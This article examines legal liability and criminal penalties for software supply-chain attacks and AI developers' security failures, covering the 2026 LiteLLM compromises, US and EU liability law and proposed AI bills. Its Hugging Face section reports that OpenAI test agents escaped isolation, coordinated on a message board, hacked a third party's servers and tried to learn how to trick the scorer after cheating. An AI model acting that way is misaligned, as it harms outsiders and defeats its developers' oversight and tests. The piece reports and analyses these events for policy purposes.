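# Liability and Criminal Penalties for Insecure Software Supply Chains and AI Developers' Security Failures

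## Supply-chain attacks, AI developers' security failures and the legal terms

A software supply-chain attack is an attack that reaches its victims through software they trust, such as a tampered package, update or build tool. The attacker breaks into one supplier, and that supplier's users then install the malicious code themselves, usually without noticing. AI developers, the companies that train and test AI models, suffer such attacks like anyone else. In July 2026 one of them was also the source of an attack, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company. (AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, with little human direction.)

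Much of the loss in these cases falls on people who did not make the mistake that let the attacker in. This has led to a legal dispute over whether firms should pay damages when their poor security harms others, whether they and their executives should face prosecution, and whether either threat would make them more careful. Much of the dispute depends on who could have stopped a given attack and at what cost, which in turn depends on how software is built and delivered.

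### How one tampered release reaches thousands of firms

Programmers write only part of a modern program. Much of the rest comes from packages, ready-made pieces of code that do common jobs. Programmers download these from a package registry, a public service that stores and distributes them. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Each package has a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, who looks after the code. To publish a new version, the maintainer (or an automatic build system acting for the maintainer) sends the registry a file and a secret token that works like a password. The registry checks the token, stores the file and lists it as the newest version. Nobody at the registry reads the code first. People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and the registry relies on outside researchers and users to report the bad ones, according to PyPI's *Incident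 Report* (2026).

At the other end, a developer types one command, and an installer program downloads a package, the other packages it depends on, and the packages those depend on in turn. A package's list of dependencies may name an exact version of each, which programmers call pinning. If it gives only a minimum version, or no version at all, the installer normally takes the newest one it can find. Many companies leave this step to build servers (often called CI/CD pipelines), which rebuild and test a program when someone changes it. A malicious release that is the newest version for an hour is therefore installed on many machines in that time, including some at firms where nobody has heard of the package.

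LiteLLM, an open-source tool run by the company BerriAI, lets a program call many different AI models through one interface. According to PyPI, it is installed 15 to 20 million times a week. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis of PyPI's public data, found that 2,337 packages depend on LiteLLM directly, and that 2,054 of them (88%) had settings that would have allowed the malicious versions of March 2026. Of those, 283 set no limit on the version, 1,388 set only a minimum, and 383 set a maximum that was still too high. PyPI estimated from download traffic that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. That share is probably lower than 88% because many developers keep a lock file, a record of the exact versions they last used, which the installer follows even when the packages allow other versions.

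So some of the victims could easily have protected themselves. Besides lock files, PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. By then someone has usually caught the malware. But a cooldown can also delay an urgent security fix, and it protects a firm partly because other people examine or install the release sooner.

Build servers also hold valuable secrets, because their work requires keys to cloud accounts, private code and often the registry itself. If malware copies a publishing token from one of these servers, the thief can release tampered versions of the victim's packages, which then steal more tokens from the machines that install them. Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025, automated this cycle. It searched each infected machine for npm tokens and used them to publish infected versions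 of the victim's other packages, so no attacker had to pick the next target. Another self-spreading npm worm, CanisterWorm, appeared between 20 and 23 March 2026. The security firm Integrity360 places it in the same campaign that reached LiteLLM a day later.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

The March attack began in another company's product, Trivy, an open-source scanner made by Aqua Security that developers use to check their software for known weaknesses. The timeline in SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) starts in late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw took a privileged access token from Trivy's code repository. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder kept some access. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for build servers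 to malicious code. Four minutes later, a tampered version of Trivy itself went out.

LiteLLM's build server installed Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, so it automatically picked up the tampered scanner. The scanner ran during the build, where it could reach the project's secrets, and the attackers gained the means to publish LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March they released version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 ran this code whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program there used LiteLLM.

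Reports differ on how the malicious releases reached PyPI. Some say the poisoned build published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed the official build system and uploaded them directly to PyPI, probably through a maintainer's account. The second explanation fits the evidence better, since FutureSearch found no release in LiteLLM's public code repository matching either malicious version.

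How long the releases stayed up is also in dispute. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, the figure that most coverage repeats, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI, the registry that removed the releases, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure deserves more weight because it comes from its own records, with a first user report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. According to Integrity360, FutureSearch's staff discovered the malware at 11:48, half an hour after a 40-minute window would have closed. They noticed it only because a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed.

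The number of victims is even less certain. In August CloudSEK (2026), a security firm, said it had identified more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines as potentially affected. CloudSEK reconstructed these figures from captured files and, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), stresses that they still need independent verification. SOCRadar, a competitor, then reviewed 2,188 organisation-level records from the exposure data and rated 56% of the matches as high confidence. Even a high-confidence match establishes only whose system a file came from, not that anyone used the credentials in it.

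SOCRadar also found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95%) appear in the data before 24 March, when the tampered LiteLLM releases came out. The earliest record dates from 19 March, eighteen minutes after the tampered Trivy release. Most of the "LiteLLM victims" were therefore Trivy victims. This matters in court because a claimant has to show which supplier's failure caused the loss, and in most of these cases the attack is popularly named after the wrong supplier.

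The immediate burden fell on the firms and developers who had installed the releases. LiteLLM told them to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen and replace it, which for a large company means searching hundreds of systems. SOCRadar cites an assessment by CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, that the attackers also got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage and took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The attack also disrupted BerriAI, which stopped all releases, rebuilt its build system and hired the forensic firm Mandiant.

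Several parties could have stopped the attack from spreading. Aqua could have replaced all its credentials at the same time. BerriAI could have pinned Trivy, or kept the scanner away from its publishing credentials. LiteLLM's users were protected if their version was pinned, which is why customers who ran its official Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of the software) were not affected.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

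Seven months later, LiteLLM was attacked again, by a route that began inside the company. In an analysis for LiteLLM, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Wang (2026) traced the attack to 27 May, when someone put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key.

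On 10 October an attacker used it. The tool contained an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, the account where the company keeps its code, which let the attacker change anything there. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens. The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way, but failed because few people had the right to approve it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction.

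The remaining safeguard was LiteLLM's release process, which normally requires an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to ship fixes faster, letting any two engineers start and approve a release between them. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and so could do both. Wang points out that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it may have done more to make the attack harder to notice than to make it possible.

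The tampered version 1.107.0 was released on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 while the company woke the people who had access to them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach. The account holder is billed for any use of those models.

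The two attacks hit the same package with similar malware, but they differed in what a careful user could have noticed. In March the malicious versions came from outside the project's normal release process. FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers, a free PyPI feature that ties uploads to a project's official build system, would have prevented them, and LiteLLM adopted it afterwards. In October the official pipeline itself built and published the tampered release, with two valid approvals, so checking where the release came from would not have caught it. The official Docker image, which was safe in March, also carried the malware in October. Pinning an older version or waiting a few days to update still protected users.

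They also differ in fault. In March BerriAI was careless, but it was also a victim of its own supplier. In October its staff had found the exposed key, knew it needed cancelling, and left it working for more than four months. The users harmed by the lapse could not have known about it.

### Three ways an AI developer's security can fail

An AI developer can install a compromised dependency, release internal material by accident, or lose control of agents that then break into outside systems. People tend to call all three a "breach", although different parties bear the loss in each case.

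An AI developer with a compromised dependency is in the position BerriAI was in that March. SOCRadar counts Mistral AI, a French developer, among the targets of TeamPCP's 2026 campaign. A developer attacked this way is a victim, but if it releases infected packages, it also passes the attack on to its users. Its customers are exposed even when its own systems are not breached, because their keys to its models are stored on build servers it doesn't control. The captured files contained OpenAI keys from 157 organisations.

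Accidental release is the least harmful of the three to outsiders. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, on npm as part of an ordinary release. Anthropic mainly lost the secrecy of its own code. Because it bore most of the harm itself, it had enough reason to be careful without the threat of a lawsuit. That would change if a developer accidentally released something that outsiders could use to harm third parties, such as customer data or working credentials.

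When AI agents break into outside systems, the harm starts at the AI developer. The main example is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. The main model tested was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face and other services.

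METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, established the scale of the attack on Hugging Face in a 91-page analysis published on 26 August. According to the summary in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), some 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

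What OpenAI knew before the attack matters most for the law, and the company has been fairly open about it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet when they should not have. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and then resumed the tests. Those leading the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating or understand what that meant. The core of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July.

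OpenAI did not notice the intrusion before Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents on 20 July. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July. In its 37-page technical report, also dated 26 August, the company conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

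OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Outsiders have read the agents' logs for that week, about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' written reasoning. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of May and June, and what happened in those weeks would determine whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

The two investigations largely agree on why the agents did it. Most of the agents had already got the answers by cheating, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the main reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions online, but it also found that reasoning about the scorer kept many of them working on Hugging Face after they had the answer. OpenAI's version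 of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Neither report describes a human ordering the attack. The attack continued even though one agent, in reasoning that OpenAI published, described the attack on a third party as "arguably unauthorized".

OpenAI chose to run the test with reduced safeguards, but the agents took over Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used, and reported no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, though it lost time because it locked away the model responsible and delayed other training runs.

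### The legal terms

In law, negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. BerriAI's failure to revoke its key looks clearly careless, but a judge would still ask whether the company owed any duty to strangers who downloaded a free package.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. US courts traditionally reserve it for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. If it applied to AI agents, a claimant would have to show only that the agents caused the loss, not what OpenAI's staff understood in May.

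Product liability law makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. It is often called strict liability, but many US courts judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to a negligence test. How this law applies to software has long been unclear because courts have disagreed about whether code is a product.

In the US, the economic loss rule generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss without injury or property damage, though the details vary by state. Nearly all the victims' losses in 2026 were financial, such as staff time spent replacing keys, cloud bills and investigation costs. A claimant can therefore prove carelessness and still recover nothing, unless a contract or an exception to the rule allows recovery.

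Platform immunity is the protection that Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services against many lawsuits over content that others supply. Congress passed it with message boards in mind. Package registries also distribute what other people upload, which raises the question of whether Section 230 protects them too.

The mental element is the state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, that a prosecutor must prove. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway; ordinary carelessness is usually not enough for a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, carries criminal penalties and lets some victims sue. Its central offences require that someone knowingly or intentionally got into a computer without permission. TeamPCP's members plainly did this, but an engineer who merely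 forgets to cancel a key does not. At Hugging Face, the agents were the only participants whose recorded reasoning raised the question of permission.

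## The case for making firms pay damages

Most victims of the 2026 attacks have little prospect of compensation, because the economic loss rule is an obstacle to most negligence claims and most software licences disclaim liability. Some people object that this is unfair, but the more developed argument for damages is that they encourage prevention. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), liability gives a company a direct financial reason to look for risks and build protections before it releases a powerful AI system. Economists have long made the same argument about software, and a small calculation shows how it works and where it can fail.

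### What a firm counts and what it ignores

A firm deciding whether to buy a security measure compares its price with the losses the firm expects it to prevent. The firm counts its own losses, such as investigation costs, downtime and lost customers, but has no financial reason to count losses that fall on other people. Economists call these external costs, and the usual example is the harm a factory causes by polluting a river.

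Suppose a software company could spend $2m a year on a closely guarded system for publishing its releases. (All the figures are invented.) The system would cut the chance of a compromise from 4% a year to 1%. A compromise would cost $200m in total, of which $20m would fall on the company and $180m on its users and other outsiders.

The measure reduces the risk by three percentage points. For society, that is worth 3% of $200m, or $6m a year, three times the measure's $2m price. For the company, it is worth only 3% of $20m, or $0.6m, so the company declines. Its managers may be competent and well informed, but they have counted only the company's own losses.

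If the victims can sue and have an even chance of recovering their $180m, the company expects each compromise to cost it $20m plus half of $180m, or $110m. The measure now saves the company $3.3m a year, so it buys the measure. In this example, any chance of recovery above about 26% is enough to make the measure worth buying.

The result changes again if the company can pay at most $30m in damages before going bankrupt. An even chance of losing $30m adds only $15m to the expected cost of a compromise, bringing the total to $35m. The measure would then save the company $1.05m, so the company declines to adopt it. Even if the victims were certain to win, the saving would be only $1.5m.

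Written out, the company buys the measure if:

cost of the measure < fall in the yearly chance of a compromise × (the firm's own loss + chance of having to pay × amount it would pay)

A firm would pay the damages it owes or the money it has, whichever is less. A legislature can therefore strengthen the incentive to improve security by making claims easier to win, letting victims recover more kinds of loss, or making sure someone can pay.

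Customers can rarely tell which software is secure, so they cannot easily solve the problem themselves by paying more for secure products, and a vendor that spends more on security has trouble charging for it. Many victims also have no contract with the firm whose security failed. A firm whose supplier ran Aqua's scanner Trivy, for example, had no say in how Aqua replaced its credentials.

### When the firm cannot pay

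Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so liability gives a company with $30m no more reason to prevent a $1.8bn loss to outsiders than a $180m loss.

The problem is common in software because a startup, or one volunteer, can publish a package that thousands of companies install. If the October release of LiteLLM cost 2,000 companies $50,000 each in staff time, the total would be $100m, which few startups could pay. OpenAI could easily pay for an incident the size of the one at Hugging Face. For the largest AI developers, the problem arises in rarer and far worse cases, such as an attack by AI agents that disabled hospitals across a country.

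Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, since an insurer can pay damages that the firm can't. Suppose the law made the $30m company insure itself for the full $180m. An insurer that checked for the guarded release system would charge $2.7m a year less if the company had one, because the system cuts the insurer's expected payouts by that amount (3% of $90m). The company would also avoid $0.6m of its own losses, so it would again save $3.3m in total and would buy the system.

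But if the insurer cannot see which firms have the system, it has to charge them all the same premium. The company then saves only its own $0.6m, less than the $1.05m it would have saved without insurance. So compulsory insurance can make security worse if insurers check badly, and the October attack on LiteLLM suggests that checking would be hard. An insurer that sent out a yearly questionnaire probably would not have learned about the uncancelled key or the relaxed approval rule.

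A minimum capital rule would instead bar a firm from the business unless it had enough money to pay for the harm it might cause. In the example, with an even chance of recovery, the company would need about $93m for the measure to be worth buying. Shavell compared such rules with compulsory insurance in 2005 and warned that they can exclude firms whose work is worth its risks. In open-source software, they would exclude most of the people who write the code.

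Neither remedy works for a disaster too large for any developer or insurer to cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that courts award punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation for the victim's loss, for near misses. These are smaller incidents which show that a developer was risking a catastrophe. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop.

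Suppose a developer worth $50bn runs tests that each year carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500bn disaster and a 1-in-20 chance of a similar incident that does $10m of damage. The developer could pay only a tenth of the damages for the disaster, so it ignores $450m of expected loss a year (0.1% of the other $450bn). To make it take that $450m into account, a court would have to add $9bn to the damages for the smaller incident ($450m × 20).

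The attraction of the idea is that the developer could pay $9bn, whereas it could never pay $500bn. Its main weakness is that the award depends on an estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened. If that estimate is ten times too high, most of the award is too. The award is also 900 times the victim's loss, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious candidate for Weil's approach, since the known losses were modest and the agents' conduct was alarming. But under that limit, the punitive award would be modest too.

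### Negligence compared with strict liability

The example so far assumes strict liability, so the company pays for any harm even if it bought the measure. Under negligence, a court would first ask whether the company had been careful enough. American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The $2m measure prevents $6m of harm a year, so a company is negligent if it lacks the measure but not if it has it.

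If the company can pay damages, it buys the measure under either rule. Negligence gives it the stronger reason, because buying the measure ends its liability, while under strict liability it only makes a payout less likely. With an even chance of recovery, the measure saves the company $4.2m a year under negligence and $3.3m under strict liability. The difference matters most for firms with little money. The company needs $70m before the measure is worth buying under negligence, and $93m under strict liability, so a company with an amount between the two would buy it only under negligence.

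That advantage depends on whether courts can recognise reasonable care. Axios notes that norms for AI safety are still emerging, which makes negligence harder to prove. Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to decide what counts as reasonable care. The firm, which knows its own systems best, decides which precautions are worth their cost, and it has a reason to invent ones that no court would yet expect.

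Negligence claims also require evidence that the defendant usually holds, such as OpenAI's records from May and June. With AI, even the developer may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes a common view among scholars that the opacity and unpredictability of AI models make existing liability law inadequate.

Other lawyers think courts can handle such cases. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying the software. Ramakrishnan, in an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a similar rule for AI models. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care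 so that victims could recover economic losses in such cases. This second change may matter more to a company in Hugging Face's position, because of the economic loss rule.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that the two rules differ most in their effect on how much risky work a firm does. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing, so it has no reason to count the harm its work still causes. Suppose a round of AI testing is worth $1m to the developer after all its own costs, but the expected harm to outsiders is $1.8m even with every reasonable safeguard. Society would be $0.8m better off without the test. The developer would run it anyway under negligence, but would cancel it under strict liability if victims could recover most of their losses. If victims had only an even chance of recovery, the developer would expect to pay $0.9m and would still run the test.

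In a negligence case, a judge would ask how OpenAI ran its hacking tests, but probably not whether it needed to run so many agents at once. Strict liability would make the developer consider whether it needed that many. It could also discourage useful work, because a firm would have to pay for all the harm it caused but seldom collects all the benefit of a valuable tool or discovery. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

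If suppliers paid for every loss regardless of how users behaved, users would have less reason to take precautions such as pinning dependencies. Advocates of strict liability therefore usually accept that courts should reduce a careless claimant's damages.

### From security economics to the White House

Economists and computer scientists began to apply these ideas to computer security around 2000. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, opened *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) with cash machines. In the US, a bank had to refund a customer who disputed a withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud. Anderson argued that banks became careless when they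 could blame their customers.

The comparison shows that spending alone is a poor measure of care. It is weaker evidence for liability in software supply chains, because a bank controls most of its own cash-machine system, while the LiteLLM attack involved several independent suppliers. The countries may also have differed in other ways that affected fraud. Even so, the idea of liability spread quickly. In 2002 a panel of the US National Research Council suggested that lawmakers consider making software vendors and system operators more exposed to liability for security breaches.

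Two decades later, the Biden administration became the first US administration to adopt the idea. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, it said it would work with Congress on a law to hold software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. The law would have stopped vendors with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts, set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses, and included a safe harbour to protect firms that followed good development practices. Under the strategy, responsibility would fall on the companies best able to prevent harm, rather than on end users or the open-source developers whose code those companies build into their products.

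Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office in January 2025. Under President Trump, federal policy on ordinary software has moved toward placing fewer demands on companies. In June 2025 Trump cancelled a Biden plan that would have required companies selling software to the government to submit evidence that they had developed it securely. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy stresses lighter regulation.

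On AI, however, the Trump administration has embraced liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On 9 October a White House task force warned AI developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

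This position is vulnerable because it depends on a threat that existing law may not support. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for the damage done by rogue agents or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In the worked example, if an administration accepts the argument for deterrence but relies on existing law, victims' chance of recovering damages stays low and the company still declines to buy the measure.

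### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The sponsors had chatbots and children in mind. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, and Durbin predicted that the threat of lawsuits would force companies "to develop their products with safety in mind". But the bill's definitions extend well beyond chatbots and children, and would cover many security failures.

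A claimant could win by showing that the developer was careless in designing the system or warning about its risks, or that it broke an express promise about the system. A claimant could also win by showing that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". This is narrower than making developers pay for any harm their systems do, because the claimant would still have to prove a defect.

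Several provisions would raise the damages a developer could expect to pay:

- Financial injury would count as harm, so the economic loss rule would no longer defeat the claims of cyberattack victims.
- Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive claims or unreasonably limit their liability.
- A court could infer a defect from the incident itself, if it was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and had no other sole cause.
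- A system that broke a safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that the law addressed, but compliance would not protect the developer from being sued. The 2023 strategy, by contrast, promised firms a safe harbour.

The bill also addresses the judgment-proof problem. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could recover from the deployer, the business or person that uses the system or offers it to others. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would be unlikely to get it if the developer is bankrupt. Deployers would therefore have a reason to avoid suppliers that could not pay for the harm they cause. They might also turn to the largest AI companies, because they cannot easily judge the security of a small one.

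It is less clear how well the bill would handle the 2026 incidents. Its definition of an AI system includes software that helps make predictions or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods", which could cover much ordinary software, perhaps including LiteLLM. Its definition of a developer makes no exception for people who give their code away.

The bill would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. The design must have been defective when the developer sold or distributed the system, and OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved. A claimant could argue that OpenAI tested the model carelessly, since the bill's definition of design includes testing, but would still have to overcome the wording about sale or distribution. The U.S. Senate bill also lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. Its definitions distinguish individuals from corporations,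 so Hugging Face itself might have no claim, even though the heading of the main provision refers to harm to businesses.

Congress could fix these gaps by amendment, and the new law might then apply to the July attack. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors' summary, the bill would cover any lawsuit filed after it became law, including one over earlier harm. The case for covering earlier harm rests on compensating victims, because the law could not make anyone more careful in the past.

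The bill would leave states free to keep stronger protections that follow its principles. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's office says her broader draft from March 2026 would also let attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective design and failure to warn. But that draft seeks to override state AI regulation, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's alert *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

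It is also uncertain whether the White House would support either proposal. In December 2025 Trump ordered a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Another law firm, Leake Andersson, notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the order did not address product liability. Bessent's later remarks suggest some sympathy for the aim, but he was defending existing law.

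### The CLAIM Act and other proposals for AI agents

After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress began to write proposals specifically about agents. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the text as a discussion draft, meaning that she published it for comment before introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers for harm caused by their agents.

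Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and this is its most important change. A developer would so have to take into account any harm its agents might do, even in a careful test. Calo expects that courts won't adopt strict liability on their own, so a developer is unlikely to face such a rule unless a legislature writes it.

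Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed a rule closer to negligence. Their bill would make a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. A developer that could prove it had set such limits would have a defence. This would reward a known precaution, but victims would bear the remaining risk. Courts would also have to decide what limits are reasonable when a developer is deliberately testing how well its model can hack.

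A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm and only to the few companies that build the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model "acted on its own". The bill would spare smaller firms and everyday uses of AI, but an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would almost certainly not be catastrophic enough for it to apply. Developers are also least able to pay for catastrophic harm, so without insurance or something like Weil's punitive damages, liability would have the least effect on the disasters the bill covers.

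The Future of Life Institute proposes a separate route for less extreme harm. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) is a model for state laws that would establish that advanced AI models are products. Developers argue that state product liability law does not apply to their models, and courts are unsure. A state could remove that doubt without writing a new standard of fault.

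### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already decided to make firms liable for damage caused by software in general. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 14 specialists from ten US government agencies met in August 2024, some wanted the US to rethink liability for cyber incidents and pointed to Europe as a model.

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace a law from 1985. Under the new directive, software, including AI systems, is a product whether a company sells it inside a device, as a download or as an online service. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity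 requirements when deciding whether a product is defective.

Several of its rules address familiar difficulties with software:

- A maker stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply security updates. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, looks mainly at the time of sale or distribution.
- A maker cannot reduce its liability by pointing to the hacker. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount.
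- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. In technically complex cases the court can also ease the burden of proof.
- Contract terms cannot exclude liability to the victim, and member states can no longer cap a maker's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, as the 1985 law allowed.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the resulting defects, as the 2023 US strategy also proposed. A volunteer's package would normally be exempt. BerriAI's position is harder to judge, because it gives LiteLLM away but also sells a version of it.

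Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. If an attacker tampered with the software of a home heating system and the pipes froze and burst, the householder could claim for the damage. The companies that installed LiteLLM could not claim for the time their staff spent replacing keys. An individual whose password the malware copied could not claim for the theft alone, because copying a password does not destroy or corrupt it.

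Business victims in Europe therefore still depend on contracts and on each country's ordinary fault-based law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The product directive also does not require makers to carry insurance. It allows member states to set up funds to compensate victims whose defendant is insolvent, but these would not give the insolvent firm any more reason to be careful.

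Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Delay by a national parliament matters because claimants generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts will take some years to decide enough cases to show how much weight they give to cybersecurity, and measuring whether firms respond will take longer.

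In the worked example, if the $180m of outside losses consisted of injuries and damaged homes, the directive could raise the company's expected costs enough to make it buy the measure. If the same $180m fell on businesses as clean-up costs and lost sales, as most of the losses did in 2026, the measure would still save the company only $0.6m a year under the directive, so the company would not buy it.

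## The case for criminal penalties

A company pays damages from its own funds, so the managers who turned down a precaution seldom pay them. Shareholders bear most of the cost, and insurers often share it. A company that expects to pay less in damages than it saves on security can treat the damages as a business expense. Advocates of criminal penalties argue that prison punishes the people who make the decisions, who can't pass the sentence on to shareholders or insurers.

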